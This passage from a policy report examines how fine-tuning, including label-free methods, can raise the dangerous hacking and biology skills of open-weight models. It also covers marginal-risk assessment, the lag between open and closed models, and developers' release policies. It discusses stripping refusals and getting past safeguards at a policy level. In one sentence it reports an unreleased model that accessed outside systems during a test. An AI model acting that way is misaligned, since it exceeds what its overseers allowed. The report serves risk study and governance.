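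### How far further training took two open models

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 show how much a well-resourced developer can add to public weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test. The unfiltered successor gained 57.2 points over K3. The filtered one gained 47.7 points, about five-sixths as much, even though Moonshot had removed the security material it could identify.

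*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a similar case. Zhipu AI achieved GLM-5.3's improvements in programming and computer tasks solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing its design.

These gains contrast with OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss, but they are consistent with OpenAI's explanation for that failure. If a model mainly lacks the general ability to carry out long tasks on a computer, a few hundred hacking challenges will not help it much. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work, and the general skills the model learned seem to have carried over to hacking. Some security material may also have passed through the filter.

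A worst-case test that trains a model only on the dangerous subject can therefore miss the most effective way to make it dangerous. Someone who fine-tuned K3 on hacking challenges in July might have seen as little improvement as OpenAI did and declared the weights safe. Three months later, Moonshot got a far higher score from the same weights.

Very few attackers could repeat Moonshot's work. The company has not said what the work cost, and a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters is expensive even to run. But the result fits METR's example of a company that retrains a model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

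### Whether label-free training would change the results

Label-free training would overturn a developer's finding that a model is not dangerous if it brought out skill that the developer's own fine-tuning had not. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 54 per cent on some test, and a developer with $2 million and expert labels has raised its score from 30 to 45 per cent. If a label-free method reached 45 per cent for $500,000, more people could afford to train the model to that level, but it would still not be dangerous. The method would have to raise the score by at least nine more points to overturn the finding.

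For gpt-oss, this seems unlikely. In most direct comparisons, training on correct answers worked at least as well as label-free training. OpenAI had also tried several methods that need no expert labels. On Tacit Knowledge, the model's most common answers were no more accurate than its individual ones, so majority votes would have provided little useful training signal. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on protocols in which o3 had planted errors, so no expert had to mark them, but the model still scored below the experts.

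The strongest reason for doubt is that OpenAI's training sets were small, which the paper attributes to the careful expert work they required. A method that learns from unlabeled questions could use many more. But when Shrivastava and colleagues gave simple label-free methods over ten times as many examples, the models mostly failed to improve. More questions would help only if gpt-oss could already find errors in protocols, but not reliably.

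A model closer to the threshold could cross it with a gain of two or three points, and label-free methods have produced gains of that size in many models. OpenAI's thresholds are secret, so nobody outside the company can say how close gpt-oss came to them.

Free labels could also overturn a conclusion that relied on few people being able to pay. OpenAI's conclusion did not rely on this, because the company assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and found that even this attacker would fail. The researchers noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their datasets, but they took this as a reason to consider their result an upper limit. Had the fine-tuned model reached High, they might have argued that hardly anyone could repeat the training, and a method that needed no experts could have undermined that argument.

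Inkling's test has a more basic weakness, because Thinking Machines did not report trying to raise the models' dangerous skills by any method. An attacker with ordinary labelled data might therefore already be able to raise them above the level its study found. Labels may also not be the main expense. Running Inkling at full precision takes at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of its H200s, and training takes more memory than running. Inkling-Small is much easier to run, and a compressed version fits on a single B300. Free labels would therefore cut the cost of adapting the smaller model by a larger proportion.

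Label-free methods change very little for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, because their best-documented risk is hacking, and a program can already check the results of most attempts. Neither release has a published attempt to train the weights further, including in general computer skills.

A developer who has already run a test like OpenAI's could check the effect of labels with fairly little extra work. It would train the same starting model on the same questions without the answers, and use the answers only to score the result. A higher score than the labelled version's would mean that the first test had underestimated how capable fine-tuning could make the model. An equal score would not change that estimate, but it would show that an attacker could reach the same capability without paying experts. No such comparison seems to exist for any of the models in the table.

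## Comparing a release with models already available

A developer whose model could help criminals may still argue that publishing the weights would add little danger, because people can already download models that are almost as good. Even when this argument is sound for one release, it can be misleading over ten, because the small increases in danger add up. Cheap fine-tuning also complicates the argument, because it makes the new model more useful to attackers but does the same for the older models they already have.

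### Six steps for measuring added risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) divide the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, but some worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The table lists the steps and the answers for one threat, the automated search for software flaws.

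| Step | What the assessment has to establish | Answer for software flaws in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A specific misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state might use a model to find flaws |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | Attackers already had automated tools, and a single flaw is enough for them |
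| Existing defences | How well technical and legal protections work | Defenders had layered security, paid rewards for reported flaws and could use the same tools |
| Marginal risk | Evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open model |
| Ease of new defences | How defenders could respond, including by using the models themselves | Language models had already extended the reach of a popular testing tool |
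| Uncertainty | The assumptions behind the other answers | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance with attackers does not change dramatically |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this field, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model lets someone with no editing skill produce them, sometimes on a phone. There were documented victims, and defences seemed hard to build.

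Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was on the internet, so the result did not show that the model made anything easier. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. On its own, though, it cannot establish whether open models increase the risk.

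Their answers for software flaws are now badly out of date, since GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on a browser. The steps are still useful because they show which answers have changed.

The result also depends on the baseline, which can be no release or the same model offered through a closed service. Comparing an open release with a closed service requires evidence about how well the service's protections work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

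They also acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to determine whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of openness, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Fine-tuning both models

If an attacker can fine-tune any open model, what a release adds is the difference between the best results of fine-tuning, not between the models' original scores. In terms of reachability, the addition at a budget B is

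Reach_B(new model) − the highest Reach_B among existing models

Suppose that fine-tuning costs $20,000 and the models get these invented scores on a test of some dangerous skill:

| Model | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 44 | 54 |

The new model adds 4 points. But a developer who fine-tuned only the new model would compare 54 with 40 and report an increase of 14. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was uneven in this way. Fine-tuning only the existing model would make the new model appear 6 points worse.

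In this example, comparing the two models as released would also give the right answer, but only because both gain 10 points from fine-tuning. Real models may gain different amounts, as the two OLMo checkpoints with the same starting score did. If the new model rose from 44 to 65, its release would add 15 points, even though the original scores differ by only 4.

Cheaper fine-tuning can also reduce how much a release adds. Suppose the new model scores 54 as released and gains nothing from more training, while the existing model scores 40 and costs $1 million to adapt. A team with $50,000 can't afford to adapt the existing model, so the release adds 14 points. If a label-free method then cuts the cost of adapting the existing model to $20,000, the team can reach 50 without the release, which now adds just 4 points. The marginal risk falls only because the existing model, which nobody can recall,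 has become more dangerous, so the drop is not reassuring.

People can already download versions of several leading models that rarely refuse requests, so an equally capable new model adds little risk even if its refusals are easy to remove. If the new model is more capable, removing its refusals gives people access to skills that no existing model offers.

The comparison can also depend on the attacker's budget. Kimi K3.1 Pro is expensive even to run, so someone with $1,000 might get better results from a smaller, older model. That person may not have to wait long for an affordable model that performs as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer hardware match leading systems within a year. A release can therefore raise the risk from well-funded organisations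 immediately and the risk from individuals months later.

### Ten small additions

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of a dangerous skill, and experts consider any model that scores 54 or higher dangerous. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 2 points to what people can already download. But the seventh model reaches 54 and the tenth reaches 60, so the ten releases together raise the best available score by 20 points.

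Measurement error makes the problem worse. If the test is accurate only to within 3 points, each developer will find no detectable improvement over the previous model. After ten such findings in a row, the overall increase could still be very large.

Equal gains on a test may also add unequal amounts of harm, so a 2-point gain alone doesn't show how much harm a release would add. If each release scored 2 points higher than the last, and expected harm started at $1 million a year and doubled with each release, the first release would add $1 million a year and the tenth would add $512 million.

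Yet each developer's reasoning may be correct for its own release. If the tenth developer withholds its model, attackers can still use the ninth, which scores 58. The least cautious company can set the baseline for all the others. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

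OpenAI has itself cautioned that small additions can accumulate in this way, and has proposed weighing a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. In the example, an absolute limit of 54 would stop the seventh release even though it adds only 2 points. But the limit would also stop a model that scores 54 when people can already download one that scores 58, and withholding that model would achieve very little.

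A developer could partly solve this by comparing its model with both the best open model today and the best one a year ago. If the ten releases came out over a single year, the last developer would report an increase of 2 points over today's best model and 20 points over last year's. The 2-point increase estimates what this developer's decision can change, while the 20-point increase shows how much more protection everyone else may need.

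### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model gains time only until someone releases an equally capable one. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how much time defenders have. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes this comparison with an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has its own general index and a separate one for cybersecurity, which Barry used to assess GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the British government's institute, ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Some were short tasks that each tested a specific skill, and others required a long attack on a simulated network.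 *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What the tests measured | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
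| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best models since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Several | 8 to 10 months |

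Some of the differences come from the date on which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Open models also seem to be further behind on some skills than on others. AISI found a larger gap on long attacks than on short tasks, but considers the evidence from long attacks weaker because it had fewer of them. When a model got stuck partway through an attack, the researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

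The gap between the public and private benchmarks may arise because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how an open model would do on an unfamiliar task, and open models are further behind than they appear in the most popular rankings.

A single test can give a very different impression. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, which was then only about two months old.

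Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting only public models is a reasonable way to find out what an ordinary attacker could already use. It is less useful for predicting what open models will soon be able to do, since an unreleased model may already have a dangerous skill that public models lack.

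Months can also be translated into ability. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete half the time, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The ratio between them is then

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When a closed model can handle tasks that take a person 12 hours, an open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

The gap between open and closed models is not reliably closing. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for one index of general ability and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened from the 6 to 10 months seen during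 most of 2025, but warned that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps in closed models.

These estimates mostly describe models as their developers released them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Someone could also shorten the gap by fine-tuning an open model, as Moonshot did by training Kimi K3 further, so an estimate of "four to seven months behind" doesn't guarantee defenders that much time.

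Price also matters. Each attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with a Claude model, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was considerably weaker on these attacks, so the extra attempts might not make up the difference, but they would help on any task it can sometimes complete.

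### Whether openness helps defenders

Defenders can use open models too. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that when Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3, it argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may not get access that way.

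Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports this view and a reply from Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who considers it overstated. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

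Delangue's argument works best when one organisation can repair software for everyone, and less well when a hospital has to test each update before installing it on machines that patients depend on. Biology often has no equivalent of a software update, so a model that helps attackers and defenders equally may still favour the attackers.

Even frequently updated software can be vulnerable. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before they reach users. In an experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Getting the fixes to users sooner would have protected them, but better tools for finding flaws would not have, because Mozilla's programmers had already found and repaired these flaws.

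An alternative to releasing open weights is to give defenders early access to closed models. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after the model's announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that attackers now had access to similar abilities through GLM-5.3, though they accepted that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders. The defenders' head start was short, and finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the fix. Anthropic sells closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones, so both have a commercial interest in this dispute.

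Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights misses the main weakness, fine-tuning, because customers can fine-tune some closed models too. How far that is true depends on how well companies supervise their fine-tuning services. Gomes adds that restrictions would push users towards unofficial suppliers, foreign providers and other places with weaker oversight, and would hurt countries that lack the chips to train their own models. Gomes would rather build controls into the computing hardware.

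The evidence that restrictions displace risk is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but not how many attackers would find an equally good model if a developer kept its weights private.

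Events since GLM-5.3's release give some support to its defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its weights came out, and considers this a reason not to ban open models. But this is very little evidence of safety, because a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate an attack, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Özcan and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse should not count as evidence of safety. That goes too far, because several years without such misuse would be evidence if attacks were investigated well.

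### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An experiment could test whether defenders need open weights. Researchers would give some security teams an open model, others registered access to a closed model and the rest neither, then measure how quickly each team found and fixed the same flaws. If teams with registered access did as well as those with open weights, much of the defensive case for releasing the weights would disappear. The experiment would have to include volunteers and small organisations that would struggle to register, because Zhipu AI's argument is mainly about them.

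To assess Papadatos's argument, researchers would need to know how long different organisations take to install a fix and how soon attackers can exploit the flaw. Suppose attackers need 5 days, browser users get the fix in 3 and hospitals install it in 60. An open model that speeds up the discovery of flaws might help browser users but leave hospitals exposed for 55 days per flaw. It would be good evidence for Papadatos's argument if, after a major open release, losses rose at organisations that install fixes slowly but not at those that install them quickly.

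Investigators could also record which model an attacker used, whether someone had fine-tuned it, and whether an older model could have done the same job. The last is the hardest to determine, but researchers could test it by giving the older model the same task after equally expensive fine-tuning. If the older model succeeded as often as the newer one, the release probably added little to that attack. If it failed repeatedly, the attack would be direct evidence of marginal risk. Four of the seven studies Kapoor and colleagues examined lacked such evidence.

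## What developers' release policies require

OpenAI, Meta and Zhipu AI have each published or co-written a policy under which developers test a model by fine-tuning it for harm before releasing its weights. None of these policies specifies how many dollars the imagined attacker can spend. Only Meta's is worded broadly enough to require a new assessment when someone else invents a cheaper way to fine-tune. The lack of such a requirement in the other policies matters because a developer who learns of the method before release can retest the model and change its plans, but after release it can do little more than warn people.

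A policy that accounted for cheap fine-tuning would have to specify whether the developer must test modified weights, how much to assume an attacker can spend, what requires the developer to reassess the model when methods improve, and what happens if the model fails.

### OpenAI and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. The tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, including through fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights, but the policy does not specify how much fine-tuning to test. OpenAI's researchers assumed a seven-figure budget for gpt-oss, but a later team could presumably assume a much smaller one and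 still comply.

Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised this version because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The criticism applies mainly to models that OpenAI keeps closed, including those that customers can fine-tune through its service.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion to its *Preparedness Framework* covering its legal obligations, and said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework by August, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

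Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is more specific about open weights. If Meta is considering an open release, it must train the model in the dangerous subject and try to find the most an attacker could achieve. Thinking Machines' published test of Inkling would not have met this requirement, because the company described only the removal of refusals. When Meta tests its safeguards, it must also consider attackers who continue to train the model.

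Meta's policy lets the company consider how much misuse would cost attackers and whether they could get the necessary computing, materials and laboratories. This is reasonable, but it means a new method could change Meta's conclusion. If Meta judged a model acceptable to release because adapting it cost $1 million, a method that did the same for $20,000 would invalidate that judgement. The policy doesn't say what cost would be high enough.

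Small gains from fine-tuning can matter too. Meta first tests a model's hacking on simple challenges, and the model stays at "moderate or lower" risk if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of them within ten attempts in every category. Suppose that all the challenges are equally hard, the attempts are independent, and the model succeeds with probability p each time. It reaches the limit when

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

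which makes p about 13 per cent. A model that succeeds 8 per cent of the time would solve only 57 per cent of the challenges within ten attempts and need no further tests. If fine-tuning raised its success rate by 5 points, Meta would provisionally rate it High and hold back the release until it had finished a set of harder tests.

Before April 2026, Meta's rule for a High-risk model was "Do not release". The rule is now "Deploy with mitigations", provided that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also lowered the threshold for the High rating, so more models should receive it. A model now has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, rather than "uniquely enable" one.

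For open weights, the new rule ought to be almost as strict as the old one. Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard in biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and 40 per cent of the time under typical attacks. Anyone with the weights could cheaply remove those refusals, so they should not satisfy Meta's requirement to consider attackers who keep training the model, though filtering the training data might. However, the policy does not explicitly rule out counting refusals as a safeguard in an open release, so a reviewer under pressure to publish could accept them.

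Meta will have to apply these rules to Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes as the most advanced model Meta had on the market. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, reports that in August, five days after launching it as a closed model, Meta promised to publish its weights. The policy gives a move from closed to open as an example of a change that requires an updated safety report. Since Meta has promised to include details of how it drew out a model's abilities and the time and resources it spent, the report should show how well-resourced an attacker Meta assumed.

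### A framework for open weights alone

The policies of OpenAI and Meta cover both closed and open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the leading systems. Zhipu AI wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. They adapted it from an earlier framework for advanced models in general. Many of the protections in that earlier framework, such as identity checks and filters, work only while the developer controls access.

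The *Framework* divides potential attackers into four tiers.

| Attacker | What they can do with a released model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run it with existing software and use published tricks to get past its refusals, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single server with public tools, including LoRA |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune all of its weights and build software that lets it carry out long tasks |
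| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to those of the developer's own team |

A company with a closed model can try to exclude some of these people, but an open release reaches all of them. Label-free fine-tuning would probably help the two middle tiers most, because they can train a model but may have no experts to grade its answers. Well-resourced actors can pay for labels, and ordinary users don't train models, although they can download the models that others publish.

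The tiers describe skills and equipment but not budgets. A developer could therefore test against a "professional team" with $50,000 or with $500,000 and report the same tier. Adding a budget to each tier would let readers compare two developers' results.

The *Framework* also recommends lower capability thresholds for open models. A company can evaluate a closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place, but it should evaluate an open model by the capabilities a well-resourced attacker could bring out through fine-tuning. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 54 points on a test and the best known fine-tuning adds 10 points. An open model would then have to score below 44 as released, while a closed model with good controls could score higher.

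Developers have to judge how much lower the threshold should be. They weigh the settings in which people will use the model, the range of attackers, the capability that fine-tuning can produce, and society's ability to withstand the harm. A release is unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. This test covers the right considerations, but two careful developers could apply it to the same model and disagree.

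Worst-case fine-tuning is necessary before any open release within the *Framework*'s scope. Developers should also consider other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights, compressing it or merging it with another model. Auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal activity. Any one training run gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, so the *Framework* is too optimistic in describing these tests as giving tighter upper bounds. Meta's aim to "upper bound" a model's capabilities is too optimistic for the same reason.

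The results place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that other people have stripped of refusals or fine-tuned for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by admitting vetted researchers or by hosting the model while it considers publishing the weights.
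- **Red:** The model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot suspend it. Responding is then up to the people and companies that host, adapt and use the model. This makes the quality of the assessment before release much more important.

### When someone else finds a cheaper method

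The table compares the policies' answers to the four questions, together with Thinking Machines' less formal one.

| Policy | Test of modified weights | Attacker's budget | What prompts a new assessment | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if it plans to release the weights | Not stated | Significant changes to the model or to how people can use it | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
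| Meta, April 2026 | Yes, including training in dangerous subjects | Not stated, though Meta may consider costs | Any change in circumstances that materially alters the earlier assessment | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, November 2026 | Yes | Four tiers without dollar amounts | Material changes to the model, its training, its tools or the form of release | Restricted or staged release, or suspension |
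| Thinking Machines, July 2026 | Yes, with refusals removed | Not stated | Not yet specified | Stop conditions still to come |

Under the *Framework*, developers should test again after a material change in training data, post-training methods, model design, tool use or release method. All of these are naturally read as changes by the developer. On this reading, Zhipu AI would have to repeat the affected tests if it adopted a new kind of reinforcement learning for its next model, but not if a university published a label-free method that worked on its existing model, because neither that model nor its release would have changed.

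"Post-training methods" could also be read to include methods that other people use. The *Framework* defines a model's dangerous capability by what an attacker could extract from it, and that amount grows when methods improve. In the example above, a new method that adds 15 points instead of 10 would lower the acceptable score from 44 to 39, and a model that scored 42 would no longer be safe to publish. On this reading, the developer should test again, but a developer who had already announced a release date would have a strong incentive to prefer the narrower reading.

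An explicit trigger for retesting would remove the doubt. For example, the policy could require a new test whenever a public method substantially lowers the cost of reaching a given score on comparable models, or raises the score achievable on a given budget. It could also require the developer to check for such methods shortly before publishing the weights, since several months may pass between the main tests and the release.

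Meta's policy covers a cheaper fine-tuning method in principle, because it is a change in circumstances that could materially alter an assessment that relied on cost. But the policy's examples of such changes are a major incident and a move to open weights, and Meta decides whether a change is material. Meta also reviews the whole policy at least once a year, after which it may choose to reassess some models.

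If the weights are already public, Meta's rule requires only an updated report. Hospitals and software companies could still learn of a new danger from it, and hosting sites could use it to decide which adapted versions to remove. It could also change the decision about whether to release the next model.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a model step by step and can stop at any step before publishing the weights. For example, Zhipu AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, from 14 to 28 August 2026. According to the German site KIberblick (2026), the company said that the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected, and the model's score on a test of exploiting software flaws had risen to 54.4, from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

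*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Concordia AI was not wholly disinterested, since it published the *Framework* with the company three months later.

Accounts differ over who could use the model during the delay. The *Framework* describes access for vetted security partners first, then wider access, then release of the weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) also describes a limited release to trusted partners. But *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), published the day after the announcement, says that subscribers to the company's programming service already had access. If so, the partners had little or no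 head start over paying customers, although the company could still monitor those customers and close their accounts.

The delay did give software maintainers some time to start fixing flaws before attackers had their own copies of the model. Zhipu AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, and the company launched a service that scans code for such flaws.

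Two weeks of hosted use would have revealed much less about the risk of the open weights. Zhipu AI had added one system to screen requests and another to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are in the weights. Hosted users were subject to all three protections, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what others would do without the first two.

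Delaying the release of weights is useful only if suitable testers run the relevant tests before the delay ends. The most informative outside tests of Zhipu AI's model came too late. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues published theirs after 32 days. If Zhipu AI had learned during the delay that simple techniques got past the safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time, it could have withheld the weights while it worked on the safeguards.

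Thinking Machines proposes a longer series of stages, which does not have to end in open weights. The table lists what a developer could learn from each stage.

| Access | Who has it | What the developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Use through the company's service | Selected defenders | What flaws the model finds and how quickly people can repair them |
| Fine-tuning on the company's computers | Vetted defenders | How much further training improves the model |
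| Direct access to the weights | Vetted safety researchers | How easily the safeguards come off and how capable the model can become |
| Monitored use | The public | What kinds of misuse people attempt |

Hosted fine-tuning is a good way to test label-free methods. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets customers supply their data, training procedure and the formula that training optimises. Researchers could use such a service to try majority voting or self-certainty on an unreleased model. If either worked better than expected, the company could investigate, withdraw access and postpone the release. The company would have to invite researchers to try this, because a careful attacker would wait for the weights instead of training a dangerous model on a monitored service.

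When Thinking Machines described this approach in July 2026, it had not decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt its progress. It said it would publish more detailed criteria, including stop conditions. Without such criteria, a company can run every stage and release the model regardless of what it finds.

Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment because it lets developers notice unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can. But a short delay will seldom catch a method that nobody has invented yet. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone publishes a method that would make a particular model dangerous. The chance that it appears within m months is

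1 − 0.98^m

The chance that the method appears during the delay is about 1 per cent for a two-week delay, 6 per cent for three months and 52 per cent for three years. A developer who plans to wait three months would therefore face a 46 per cent chance that the method appears in the following 33 months, after the weights are public.

A staged release is useful mainly because it gives people time to try existing fine-tuning methods. To protect against future methods, a developer needs a margin of safety. It could estimate how much fine-tuning methods have improved on similar models over the past year or two and withhold any model that a comparable improvement would make dangerous. The estimate would be rough, but almost certainly better than assuming no improvement.

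### Testing in proportion to risk

Few developers seem to test their open models in the way these policies describe. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose evaluation approaches proportional to those risks. They also checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none.

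One objection to heavy testing is that it would burden small developers. A university group that spent $200,000 training a model cannot spend another $1 million testing whether it can be made dangerous. If every open release required such a test, only the largest companies could release open models, and the public would lose much of the research and competition that those models make possible.

Policies can avoid this by requiring less of models that pose less risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests weighing what a test would reveal against its burden on the developer, given the developer's size and capacity. Self-imposed limits should count for less, so a large company could not skip a test because it had promised to release the model next week. The paper also recommends starting with less burdensome tests, such as multiple-choice questions,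 since a model that does badly on them may need no further testing.

That last step needs to change for open weights, because a low score on the unmodified model is weak evidence of safety. The OLMo checkpoint, for example, went from 3.5 to 55 per cent. A better cheap test would be to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it briefly and compare it with an existing open model given the same treatment. The computing might cost a few hundred dollars for a model with about 7 billion parameters. If the new model is still far behind, the developer could reasonably stop testing. The *Framework* similarly recommends simpler tests for models well below the frontier, and Meta's policy covers only models that are unusually capable in dangerous areas or took a very large amount of computing to train.

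A small developer can still release a dangerous model. A company with ten employees could download one of the strongest open models, train it further on hacking and publish the result. The risk would depend on the model's skill, not the company's size, so the company would need to test the model thoroughly. If it could not afford to, a government institute, a hosting site or the original developer might run the test or help pay for it. Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. A developer without adequate evidence could then offer restricted access instead of publishing the weights.

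Label-free methods could also make testing cheaper. If an expert charges $20 to mark an answer, 10,000 labelled examples cost $200,000. A developer who trained the model on unlabelled questions and had an expert mark only 300 answers at the end would pay $6,000, or 3 per cent as much. A result showing dangerous capability would be enough to stop the release, but a poor result would not rule out danger, because an attacker might be able to afford to train the model on labelled examples.

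## What laws and governments require

In the European Union, the United States and China, someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model using little computing power takes on few, and often none, of the legal duties of the company that built it. The EU has the most detailed rules, which require developers of the most advanced open models to consider, before release, how attackers might fine-tune the weights. But the EU judges later modifications mainly by how much computing power they used, and the most worrying ones use very little. Elsewhere, fewer laws apply. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

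### Open models under the EU's AI Act

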